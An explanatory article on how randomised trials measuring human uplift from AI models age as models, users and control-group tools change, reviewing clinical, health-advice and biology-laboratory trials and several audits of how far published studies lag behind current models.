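# How trials with human participants go out of date as AI models advance

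## What a trial of an AI model measures and why its result ages

A human-subject trial of an AI model randomly assigns people, or the tasks they work on, to one of two conditions, with the model or without it, and compares the results. The difference that access to the model makes, measured against a stated alternative such as internet search, is called uplift, and it can be zero or negative. Researchers run these trials because the cheaper method, a benchmark, scores the model on a fixed set of tasks without human participants, so it leaves out the person who will use the model. Governments and AI companies increasingly use uplift results when deciding how to release or regulate a model. But a trial can take months or years from design to publication, and AI companies often release new models faster than that.

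A trial in Kenya gives a fair idea of how long the process takes. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could help clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and deliver much of the country's primary care. Before the first patient could enrol, the team needed a trial design, a working tool inside the clinics' record system, and approval from an ethics committee, two counties and a national science commission. The ethics committee's approval number includes the year 2025, so that approval probably came early that year. Enrolment ran from 22 April to 16 July 2025, and follow-up calls to the last patients could continue until mid-August. Analysis, writing and peer review took up most of the remaining time before the paper came out on 26 June 2026,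 fourteen months after the first patient enrolled.

The tool ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI first released in May 2024, nearly a year before the first consultation. Anthropic published the safety documentation for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, while the clinics were still enrolling. Even so, this trial was fairly quick. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) was published on 9 February 2026, almost sixteen months after data collection ended on 14 October 2024. If the "23" in its ethics project number stands for 2023, the ethics file is older than all three models tested.

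### Reading the result of a trial

Random assignment lets a trial support a claim about cause. Suppose 200 people attempt a task, and a coin toss sends 100 of them to a group with an AI model and 100 to a control group with ordinary internet search. The coin toss doesn't depend on skill or motivation, so apart from access to the model, the groups should differ only by luck. If 60 people succeed with the model and 45 without it, the effect size is 15 percentage points.

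Some of that gap could still be due to chance. Researchers usually express this uncertainty as a 95 per cent confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true effect in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the trial. Here it runs from about 1 to 29 points. With 800 people and the same success rates, it would shrink to between 8 and 22. But the interval applies only to the old model, so a bigger trial would measure that model's effect more precisely without improving any estimate of the new model's effect.

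In Kenya the outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered unresolved symptoms, unplanned escalation and safety events. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2 per cent) whose officer had the tool and in 94 of 4,654 (2.0 per cent) whose officer did not. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, Agweyu and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08, where anything below 1 favours the tool. This is equivalent to five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The raw percentages slightly favour the control group instead, probably because the team randomised 103 officers rather than individual patients, and clinics contributed very unevenly. One clinic supplied 24 control patients and 329 patients whose officer had the tool.

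Methodologists distinguish several ways in which even a precise estimate can mislead. Internal validity means that access to the model, and not something else, caused the difference among these participants. In Kenya, a configuration error briefly gave some control-group officers the tool, which led to 45 recorded protocol violations, a small number in a trial of more than 9,000 patients. External validity means that the effect holds for other people, places and versions of the technology. All 16 clinics belonged to one private urban network with regular audits, and a rural public clinic might gain more from the same tool, or less.

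Construct validity is whether what researchers did and measured matches the idea they have in mind. Officers with the tool had 1.71 times the odds of writing an appropriate treatment plan, but treatment failure did not clearly fall. So whether the tool "improved care" depends on which measure is used to represent care.

### The treatment is a bundle

The Kenyan trial measured the effect of a product named AI Consult 2.0, of which GPT-4o was one part. The product passed the officers' notes to GPT-4o with a prompt based on Kenyan treatment guidelines, capped the length of the reply, and automatically displayed a green, yellow or red signal in the record system. The officers could ignore the signal, and often did. Expert physicians reviewed 1,000 red-alert outputs and judged 91.8 per cent of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice in full in only 19.5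 per cent of these cases, and in part in another 57.3 per cent. Replacing GPT-4o with a better model would not in itself change the officers' habits.

The health-advice trial showed even more clearly how much the outcome depended on the user. Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public written medical scenarios and asked them to name relevant conditions and choose a course of action. On their own, the three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases on average. People using those models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, which was worse than the control group. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. A fault in the connection to the models also meant that some participants got no reply, and the team had to replace 98 people.

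Researchers' design choices also affect what a trial measures. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that its interface for video, voice and text, which was less refined than those of public products, made some of the study's problems worse. For such trials, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, provisionally advises testing any custom interface beforehand and watching for side effects if participants are trained to use AI. It also notes that people with access to several models may do better because they can check one model's answer against another's. These precautions are sensible, but each changes what the trial measures. A trial tests a model version together with a product, its tools and safeguards, and users' skill with them, and any of these can change while the others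 stay the same.

### Four changes that age a result

A trial's result can go out of date when a company releases a new model or alters the tested model during the trial without telling anyone. It can also go out of date as people get better at using AI and as the ordinary tools available to a control group gain AI features. Readers tend to worry about the new model and overlook the other three changes.

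Much of what is known about how these changes affect trials in practice comes from the people who run them. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) approached 53 experts and interviewed 16 of them in July and August 2025 for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (an RCT is a randomised controlled trial). The interviews covered 16 studies, six of them mainly about biology or biological risk. All but one were randomised trials that compared access to a language model with a control group. Samples ranged from under 20 people to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. If the worked example above had 110 people split evenly between its two groups, with the same success rates of 60 and 45 per cent, the interval would run from about minus 3 to 33 percentage points, so a team could not rule out that the model had no effect.

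Sixteen interviews can show that a problem occurs, but not how often it occurs or how large an error it causes. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, and most were based in the United States. But three of the 16 studies will probably never be published, for proprietary or security reasons, so interviews may be the only way to learn from them.

Teams rarely rerun a trial when a successor model comes out, and the interviewees explained why. One described reviewers asking why the team had not tried some other model, as if the study were a benchmark, when rerunning it would have meant recruiting a new group of participants. Paskov and colleagues place the problem of interpreting results across models and time in their mildest category, for difficulties that other fields know well and that standard remedies still largely handle. That rating seems too mild, because the standard remedy is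 replication, and their own interviews suggest that teams often cannot replicate a trial before the next model arrives.

A model can change without notice while keeping the same name. Of the nine problems in the study, this is the only one given the highest rating for being specific to language models. One interviewee's team had planned an experiment around public models that could run code and install software tools. The team then began to see many more refusals from what was nominally the same model, and could no longer access the earlier version. The interviewee said that over three months of unnoticed updates, "you're comparing apples and oranges."

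How much an update harms a trial depends on which participants it reaches. If the 200-person trial ran for twelve weeks, with people joining both groups at an even rate, an update for everybody halfway through might cut the effect from 20 points to 10. The comparison would still be valid, because every treated participant would have counterparts in the control group from the same weeks, and the trial would find an effect of about 15 points. That would be a sound estimate of the effect of access to a changing service over the twelve weeks, but not of the effect of either version of the model.

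If the provider rolls out the update account by account, some treated participants will have the old version and some the new one in any given week, so "access to the model" means different things within a single group. If heavy users happen to get the update first, later analysis cannot easily separate the effect of the version from the effect of being a heavy user. Paskov and colleagues class this as a threat to internal validity, because the logic of a trial depends on one consistent treatment. Randomization still protects the estimate of the average effect of offering people whatever the provider served that day. But nobody could attribute that average to a particular model, and a team that never learns of the update will attribute it to the wrong one.

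Agweyu and colleagues describe the model in their Kenyan trial as the "May 2025 release" of GPT-4o, although enrolment had begun in April, and they do not explain the discrepancy. The clinics may have switched versions a few weeks in, or the date may be a slip for May 2024. If they did switch, all the officers with the tool presumably switched together, so the comparison with the control group still holds.

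The interviewees propose that providers guarantee a fixed, labelled version for as long as a study lasts. This would prevent silent changes if the companies cooperate. But newer models would still come out during a long study, so the fixed version would be less current by the end.

Trial results would go out of date even if no new models were released, because users learn. One interviewee expected complete novices to show little uplift because they do not know how to use the tool, but thought the same people might succeed after six months of learning about it. Another pointed out that if a study were repeated with the same group six months later, the participants would be more familiar with language models. However, experience does not necessarily improve results. Early enthusiasm can wear off, and Agweyu and colleagues raise the possibility that long reliance on automated reasoning erodes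 clinicians' own skills. A short trial with inexperienced users could therefore overestimate or underestimate the results that experienced users would get.

**A control group whose tools contain AI.** Bean and colleagues told their control group to use whatever they would normally use at home, which in 2024 mostly meant a search engine or a trusted website such as that of the National Health Service. The same instruction today would also allow the AI-written summaries that search engines put above their links and, for many people, a chatbot. In the worked example, if better search lifts the control group from 45 to 55 successes while the group with the model stays at 60, uplift drops from 15 points to 5. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem, in which gradual shifts in the reference point hide large changes in what people can do. Trials should therefore report each group's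 success rate as well as the gap between them.

Participants in the control group can also cheat by using AI. Another interviewee observed that a patient in a drug trial's control group will probably not be able to get the drug, whereas anyone with an internet connection can open a chatbot. Researchers have tried restricted laptops, blocked websites, and an amnesty after the study in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. These measures protect the trial's internal validity, but they also produce a control group that works without tools most people now have, which makes the result harder to apply outside the laboratory.

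### What the model did then and what models do now

One interviewee complained that studies mix up how good people are at using AI for a task today with how good they might become a few years after a model's launch. People make a similar mistake when they read older trials. A well-run trial shows what a particular model did for its participants at the time, and that finding stays valid. But policymakers and users usually want to know what current models do for people now, and using the trial to answer that requires further assumptions about each of the four changes.

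Under CONSORT-AI and SPIRIT-AI, which extend medicine's checklists for trial reports and trial protocols, researchers should identify the version of the AI system and explain how they will handle updates. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), both assume a medical setting and an intervention that doesn't change. That paper offers 33 guidelines for trials of AI in any field. It lists changes to a model during a study, a threat to internal validity, separately from the question of whether findings carry over to later versions, a threat to external validity.

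Its most practical item is a template for a properly limited claim. Filled in for Kenya, it would read roughly: among patients at 16 private urban clinics between April and July 2025, assigning the clinical officer to AI Consult 2.0 on GPT-4o led to an estimated five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 (from 13 fewer to one more) than the same record system without the tool; anything beyond that needs additional evidence. This wording is clumsy but much safer than "AI does not help primary care".

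The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet checked whether following the guidelines improves research, and some of them would slow trials down. For new causal claims, the paper recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 instead of the customary 0.05. Keeping the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect then requires about 70 per cent more participants, and the model gets older while researchers recruit them. Paskov and colleagues describe the same tension between speed and rigour and recommend that policy rest on several complementary studies. The underlying problem is a mismatch between the intervention studied and the one in question, which GRADE, a method from medicine for rating the certainty of evidence, calls indirectness.

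The two medical teams treat the gap differently. Agweyu and colleagues call their result a "temporal benchmark" and think newer versions are likely to reason better. Bean and colleagues also expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether the people using them would do any better. Both expectations may well be correct. In Kenya, the physicians already approved of most of the advice they reviewed, yet the officers followed it in full less than a fifth of the time.

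## Audits of how far published studies lag behind current models

GPT-4o had been out for 25 months when the Kenyan trial was published and for 21 months when the British health-advice trial was. Three recent audits help show whether such delays are normal by measuring how far published papers trail the newest models. They measure the lag in different ways, and only one gives a separate figure for randomised trials.

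### The gap in capability

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) is the largest of the three audits. It searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers from January 2022 to the start of April 2026 that matched terms such as "large language model" or "ChatGPT". Of the 112,303 results, it kept the 18,574 that tested at least one named model on an applied task and reported a numerical result. The tasks come from medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and a large number come from other fields. There were too many papers to read by hand, so a language model from DeepSeek read the titles and abstracts and recorded which models each paper tested and what its conclusion was about.

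Gringras and Salahshoor measured the lag with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale. Release dates alone would rank a company's cheap model level with the flagship it released on the same day. The research organisation Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Each paper's gap is the score of the best model publicly available at the time of testing minus the score of the best model the paper tested.

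The median gap was 10.45 points across the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The median ranged from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education. About one paper in six tested the best model then available. The gap grew by about 4.07 points with each year of publication (95 per cent interval 3.75 to 4.45). The best available models improved by about 12.5 points a year over roughly the same period, so researchers were moving to newer models, but the models they tested improved only about two-thirds as fast as the best ones.

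Two human coders agreed on which model a paper was mainly about in only 72.3 per cent of 177 papers. This was below the level of agreement that the audit's protocol required. The protocol said to pause and fix the problem in that case, but Gringras and Salahshoor did not. Under other ways of choosing among the listed models, the median gap lies between 10.45 and 14.01 points.

### What the missing dates do to the headline

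The 10.45 figure also depends on assumed testing dates. Only 18.4 per cent of the papers with available full text gave a testing date (28 per cent in medicine, 5 per cent in coding). For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. If a team tested earlier than assumed, the best model available at the time was weaker and the true gap was smaller.

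In the 746 papers that stated a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. These papers may differ from the rest. Teams that report dates may be more careful in general and pick better models, and they more often test models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But the assumed 180 days is also likely too short. When Gringras and Salahshoor assumed 365 days instead, the median for the whole collection fell to 3.83, close to the figure for the dated papers. That drop is about what one would expect, since six months of progress at 12.5 points a year is about six points. The two medical trials also fit this explanation, since both teams took far more than 180 days to publish after data collection ended.

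The evidence still supports the claim that papers lag behind current models, but the size of the lag is very uncertain. The median lag stayed above zero under every assumption tested, and the gap on the Epoch scale still grew by at least 1.83 points a year. But "almost a generation behind" is probably too harsh a description of the models researchers chose when they ran their tests.

Assuming a delay when calculating the gap may understate how far behind a study is for its readers. If the assumed delay is zero, so that most papers are compared with the best model available on the day of publication, the median gap is 14.84 points. This larger figure is the relevant one for readers who want to use a study to judge current models, and the gap keeps growing after publication.

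### Time, tier and settings

Gringras and Salahshoor distinguish three reasons why a paper can understate what AI can do. All three could apply to a 2026 paper on GPT-4o mini. Newer generations of models have come out since GPT-4o mini was released (time lag). The team used the smaller, cheaper model although the stronger GPT-4o was already available when it came out (tier lag). The paper may also not state whether the model could search the web or use other tools (unreported settings).

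The 10.45 points combine time and tier, and there is no separate median for time. To measure tier, Gringras and Salahshoor used the 4,014 papers for which a stronger model from the same family was available, with a release date within 90 days of the tested model's. The stronger model was ahead by a median of 12.63 points. This doesn't show how common the problem is, because only papers with a positive gap were included. The median also depends heavily on one release date. In 2,588 of the papers, the comparison is between GPT-4 and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose dates in the audit are exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI dates GPT-4 one day earlier, and correcting this puts those papers outside the 90-day window and cuts the median to 8.54.

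Papers that say only "ChatGPT" are harder to classify, because OpenAI has run many models under that name. By default, the audit counts a paper that gives no version as a test of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among papers from 2025 and 2026, it lists 995 whose best model was GPT-3.5 or older, but only 207 of them name GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the others don't specify a version of ChatGPT. The default has little effect on the overall result, since the median gap fell only to 9.01 when Gringras and Salahshoor used the paper's date to help guess the version.

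Researchers cannot convert settings into points when papers don't report them. Many recent models have a reasoning mode, in which they work through intermediate steps before answering. Among papers that tested such models, 2.2 per cent of abstracts and 21.2 per cent of full texts state whether the mode was on. Among papers that tested models able to use tools, only 5.6 per cent of full texts state whether the models had any.

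### Claims about "AI" in general

A lag would do less harm if papers confined their conclusions to the models they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 per cent of abstracts (interval 47.3 to 57.9) draw conclusions about AI or language models as a class, and the odds of this rise by about 23 per cent with each year of publication. The estimate is based on 231 hand-coded papers, and using only one coder's labels would give 50.2 or 58.6 per cent, depending on the coder. The count also does not distinguish general claims backed by a dozen leading models from those backed by a single cheap one, although the former are far easier to defend.

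These findings do not show that the studies' conclusions are wrong, as Gringras and Salahshoor explicitly acknowledge, and they did not rerun any study on a newer model. If weak models were a major reason for reports that AI fails at a task, papers with negative conclusions should tend to have larger gaps than papers with positive ones. Their gaps were instead 0.29 points smaller, a difference close to zero, with an interval from 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger. This is a weak test because the papers cover very different tasks and the labels for positive and negative conclusions were less reliable than planned, but it is a reason not to dismiss a negative result just because the model was old.

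### The VERSIO-AI checklist

As a remedy, Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item reporting checklist. It covers the exact model version, the provider, the dates of testing, the reason for choosing that model tier, any human comparison, and settings such as reasoning mode, tools, prompts and the number of runs. The last item is whether the conclusion matches the evidence.

Gringras and Salahshoor want journals to reject without review any paper that omits the model version, the reasoning mode (if there is one), or a statement of whether the claim concerns the best available models, widely deployed ones or a particular tier. Reporting all three would take about two sentences. The list leaves out the date of testing, although missing dates were the largest source of uncertainty in the audit's own estimate. A companion document instead bases rejection on version and date, and Gringras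 and Salahshoor acknowledge that they haven't yet reconciled the two rules.

The checklist is for papers that test a model directly, without a trial, but its designers hope that guidelines such as CONSORT-AI will adopt its items. Trials would benefit from reporting them. For example, the exact model version and the dates on which it ran would probably have shown whether the Kenyan clinics switched to a new release of GPT-4o in May 2025.

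### Model age and claim currency

In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) examined 40 papers and reports that appeared between 18 July 2025 and 17 July 2026. For each, he counted the days from the release of the newest model it included to its publication. The median was 281 days overall, 395 days for the 25 journal articles, and 56 days for the 14 preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. The remaining item, a report from OpenAI, had a lag of 49 days. In 35 of the 40, at least one tested model family already had a public successor.

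Only three of the studies clearly reran some of their tests on a successor model. One, which tested whether ChatGPT follows the guidelines for treating prolonged seizures, began with GPT-3.5 in 2023 and added GPT-5 within about three weeks of its release. So even a journal paper can be updated late, at least when the update needs no new participants.

Iacono picked the 40 studies by hand, for variety, and his figures describe only those studies. He had no fixed search terms and no second coder, and he produced the paper in two days, using a chatbot to help find candidate studies and check calculations. Every study tested an OpenAI model, which could reflect either the field or his search method. The contrast between journals and preprints is plausible, given how long peer review takes, but a different selection could have made it much larger or smaller. In three of the preprints, all posted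 on 15 July 2026, the newest model tested was between 455 and 722 days old.

The more useful part of the paper is its distinction between model age, the time since the tested model's release, and claim currency, how far a conclusion is still supported after the models and products around it have changed. "In 2024, people using GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ named a relevant condition less often than the control group" will still be true in ten years. "Chatbots do not help the public identify illnesses" could become false with the next release or stay true through many. Both claims rest on the same trial of the same models, so a reader cannot use model age to decide which to trust.

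Iacono sorts claims into four types according to how quickly they are likely to age:

| Type of claim | Examples | Likely to age | What he asks of researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | A pass rate, a leaderboard position, "AI cannot do this" | Quickly, after a major new model | Date the claim, list newer models at acceptance, and retest if the conclusion could move |
| Behaviour of a deployed product | Refusals, use of tools, speed, cost | Quickly, whenever the product changes | Report the full set-up and what change would trigger a review |
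| Error patterns and mechanisms | Kinds of mistake, overconfidence, effects of prompt wording | Variably; a pattern can outlast a score | Retest typical failures |
| Human and institutional effects | Trust, learning, adoption, workflow | Often more slowly | Record the model and consider whether the effect depends on its capability |

For the first type, Iacono cites OpenAI's own figures on a software repair benchmark, where GPT-4o scored 33.2 per cent and GPT-5 74.9 per cent. The test set-up also changed, so the new model may not account for the whole gain. For the second, he notes that Anthropic could pass some requests made to Claude Fable 5 to an older model, Opus 4.8, if the requests triggered safeguards. Someone who recorded only the product's name would not know which model had answered.

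Nobody has yet tested whether claims age in this proposed order. The order is still useful for trials, because a single trial usually supports several types of claim. In the Kenyan trial, the physicians' favourable verdict on the tool's advice is a capability claim, which a new model could change immediately. The finding that officers seldom followed that advice in full is about people and will probably last longer. It won't last indefinitely, though, since officers might come to trust a tool that was right more often.

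### Rerunning a few cases

For important claims that are likely to change, Iacono proposes a "sentinel bridge" rather than a repeat of the whole study after every release. Before the tested model's successor appears, the team picks a small set of cases that could overturn the conclusion, such as borderline cases, the hardest items and failures that would endanger someone. When the successor comes out, the team runs only those cases. It leaves the original analysis unchanged and publishes the new results as a dated addition, even if they weaken the original conclusion.

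He also wants papers to state in advance what would prompt an update, and to add a short note at acceptance listing relevant models released since data collection. The note takes almost no effort, and every trial could include one.

The sentinel cases are harder to apply to trials. In the British study, the models on their own were already right about 95 per cent of the time, so running a few of the scenarios on a successor could show an improvement of at most about five points. Most of the benefit was lost in the models' conversations with participants, which this rerun would not test, so a sentinel set for that trial would need participants. Even for ordinary model evaluations, Iacono lists as an open question whether a small set predicts the result of a full rerun, and the same doubt applies to inferring trial results from benchmark scores.

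### Counts of randomised trials

Both audits mostly cover papers that score a model's answers without human participants. The 40 papers in Iacono's audit include a few studies of users, such as one on students' experience of a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o. GPT-4o was about 758 days old when that paper came out, and the research team used GPT-5 only to polish the manuscript. Gringras and Salahshoor give no separate figure for trials, but they cite a review by Chen and colleagues (2026), who found just 19 prospective randomised trials among 4,609 studies of language models in medicine.

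In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) measured how far published medical studies lag behind current models. They collected 11,628 records dated January 2023 to June 2026 from PubMed, the main index of medical research. PubMed labels 84 of these as randomised trials. For the 58 trials that named a model in the title or abstract, they measured the time from the newest named model's release to the trial's publication. The median was seven quarters, or 21 months, and the middle half of the trials fell between two and ten quarters. For preprints, the median was one quarter. Of the 58 trials, 62 per cent named only model families that had received no new release since 2023.

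Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that trials lag because of which models teams choose to test, more than because trials take a long time. If so, the lag should be easier to reduce, since choosing a different model is easier than speeding up a trial. Among studies of model families still under development, trials were only 0.02 quarters further behind than other designs (interval 0.50 quarters less to 0.55 more). But this comparison includes only 22 trials, and the way the paper measures lag makes the result almost inevitable.

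The lag is counted from the latest release in the model family at the time of publication, regardless of which version the team used. By this rule the Kenyan trial would be four quarters behind, because OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in spring 2025. The trial used GPT-4o, so the true figure is eight quarters. Half of the 22 trials named GPT-4, so the measure could easily miss any extra months they spent on recruitment and peer review.

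The 62 per cent figure has a related flaw. If a team chose GPT-3.5 in early 2023, when it was nearly new, and published in 2025, its study counts as a test of a discontinued model family. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute that to the choice of model, but the team may have chosen well and then taken two years to publish.

The term "ChatGPT" distorts this audit too, and more seriously, because the search patterns classify any mention of it as GPT-3.5, a family whose last listed release was in early 2023. As printed, the patterns would misclassify even "ChatGPT-4o", because they match "GPT-4" only at the start of a word. This makes some trials look much older than they were, while the rule about the latest release makes others look newer. The 21-month figure is therefore a rough estimate, though the two trials with known dates, at 21 and 25 months, suggest that it isn't wildly wrong.

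Bin Tareaf and colleagues read only titles and abstracts, and found a version or similar identifier for only half of the 58 trials, against 83 per cent of papers that compare models with each other. A trial's methods section may well include the version, so they go too far in inferring that half of the randomised evidence can't be tied to a particular model.

They advise trial teams to specify the newest available model when registering the protocol, or to treat the model as a replaceable part of the design. Both would help teams that start with an outdated model out of habit or to save money. But most of the British trial's lag built up after the last participant had finished, and choosing a better model at the start would not have shortened that part of the lag.

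## Single trials overtaken by newer models

One large laboratory trial began with the newest models and added others as they came out, much as Bin Tareaf and colleagues advise, but later models still overtook it before its results were published. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. It ran the trial because of concern that chatbots might give untrained people skills that could help them cause an outbreak. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe it as the largest and longest trial of its kind.

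### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They worked alone on five tasks over 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025. The first task was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The next three formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The last was measuring RNA. For each task, the team gave participants a goal, an equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions beyond safety training. The team randomly assigned 77 people to a group with language models and the internet, and 76 to a control group with the internet alone. Filters blocked the control group's access to chatbots and to the AI summaries in search results.

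People in the AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers (filters that stop dangerous requests) switched off. On the first day, these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 was added for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five. In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, co-author Luca Righetti counts four new frontier models launched during the trial. The whole AI group got each new model on the same day, so the comparison with the control group stayed fair. However, the result mostly reflects the models of early summer and is weak evidence about GPT-5. The paper is dated 180 days after the last session, the same delay that Gringras and Salahshoor assumed for papers without a testing date.

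Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) finished the core sequence, compared with five in the control group (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent against 55.3 per cent), though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this about six days sooner on average.

Because so few participants finished, Hong and colleagues used a statistical model that combines all five tasks. The model treats the effects of AI on the different tasks as similar, so each task's result informs the estimates for the others, and it allows for differences in skill between participants. They estimate that access to AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 in 100 novices would succeed with the internet alone, about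 28 would succeed with AI, though the data are compatible with anything from 15 to 52.

The team added this analysis after the fact because completion rates were low. Cell growing presumably accounts for much of the estimate, since far fewer people completed the other two core tasks. The 1.42 figure is a reasonable best guess, but it shouldn't be treated as a measurement of how much AI helps with the whole sequence.

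### The forecasts and the benchmark

In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group and 12 per cent of the control group would finish the core sequence. The forecast for the AI group was far too high, since four of 77 participants finished, which is compatible with a true rate of roughly 2 to 13 per cent. The forecast for the control group may have been right, because five of 76 finished, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 15 per cent.

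The trial contradicts the forecasters' estimate of AI's absolute benefit, but not their estimate of its relative benefit. They expected AI to add 15 percentage points to the success rate, and the data allow a gain of at most about seven. They also expected AI to multiply the success rate by 2.25, which the trial can't exclude because the interval for this ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures. The trial supports this in the sense that few novices finished with or without AI, but it can't rule out a large relative difference.

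The result also seems odd given the same models' benchmark scores. The AI group had access to o3 from the first day, and o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts in their own specialties on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that experts write the benchmark's questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. The other is that participants may not have used the models as well as they could have, even after four hours of training. Records of participants' behaviour give both explanations some support. Models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong supplies, so although the AI group requested materials sooner than the control group, its requests were correct only about as often. Forty per cent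 of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

Participants who used the models heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells than those who used them little. This is some evidence against the idea that participants only needed to use the AI more, though heavy use could also be a sign of being stuck.

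These causes will probably go out of date at different speeds. Wrong DNA sequences come from the models and could disappear with the next release. Hong and colleagues say that Biomni Lab, a specialised biology tool, already makes significantly fewer errors in that kind of work. Participants' habits, such as never sending a photograph, may take longer to change. The value of watching somebody's hands in a video may last longer still, unless AI products start to offer their own demonstrations. The trial can't show how much each cause contributed to the low completion rate, so nobody can adjust the 2025 result for the causes that no longer apply and get an answer for a later model.

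Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The trial's design could have made the measured effect larger or smaller. With the classifiers off, participants could get answers that a public chatbot might have refused. But they were beginners at using AI as well as at biology, and Righetti adds that other developers can take months to build useful tools on top of a new model.

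### Why the novice baseline may last longer

Righetti thinks the control group's result is valuable in itself, because experts used to disagree sharply about how well novices could manage without AI. Unlike the uplift estimate, the control group's 6.6 per cent doesn't depend on which models the other group had. The filters also removed AI from the internet, so newer chatbots or search summaries can't change what the figure means.

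Knowing the baseline success rate also helps with interpreting later trials. Righetti gives the example of a future trial that finds an uplift of 15 percentage points. If the baseline were 6.6 per cent, AI would have more than tripled the number of novices who succeed. The proportional increase would be much smaller from a baseline of 50 per cent. The baseline also helps researchers choose a sample size. The Active Site team had assumed success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it when choosing theirs. A team that starts from 6.6 per cent would need about 90 people per group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 15-point gain, and more than 300 per group to detect a doubling.

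Still, the baseline rests on five people at one laboratory in the Boston area, with eight weeks to finish. A later team also can't save money by recruiting only an AI group and comparing it with the 2025 control group, because the two groups would differ in much more than access to AI. Beginners in 2027 may have spent years learning science with chatbots, and they would still have that knowledge in the laboratory even if the filters worked perfectly. Each new trial therefore needs its own control group, which makes Righetti's proposal of roughly two trials a year demanding, since this trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year.

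A much smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows how quickly a model's faults can disappear. The team began with a version of ChatGPT that handled video and voice, but it kept telling volunteers to press a red button on machines that had none. When the team switched to OpenAI's o1 with its "deep research" mode, the problem seemed to go away. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports both stages. A report on the first stage alone would have described a failure that was already out of date.

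The final version had ten employees with no laboratory experience, five with o1 and five with only the internet. Three of the five with o1 completed a three-day task at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four with o1 and three without had completed it. The Los Alamos team rightly calls the trial a pilot. Even if o1 made no difference, about a quarter of such trials would show a first-attempt gap at least that large in its favour. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck.

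The pilot has another weakness as a test of later models. If three out of five people can do the task without AI, even a perfect assistant can't raise the success rate much. The Los Alamos team recommends tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, and Active Site's core sequence meets that standard. Few participants in the 2025 trial finished the sequence because it was so difficult, but this also means the same tasks could show a large improvement with a later model.

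### Health advice from three models of 2024

The control group in Bean and colleagues' British health-advice trial has no such protection against change, because its participants could use whatever they normally used at home. The trial, led from the University of Oxford, has also prompted a much more vocal dispute about its age.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions for each scenario. Participants then worked through one or two scenarios, using either one of the three models or, in the control group, their usual methods, until each of the four groups had 600 responses. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with participants who used a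 model (confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action, and most people in every group chose the wrong one.

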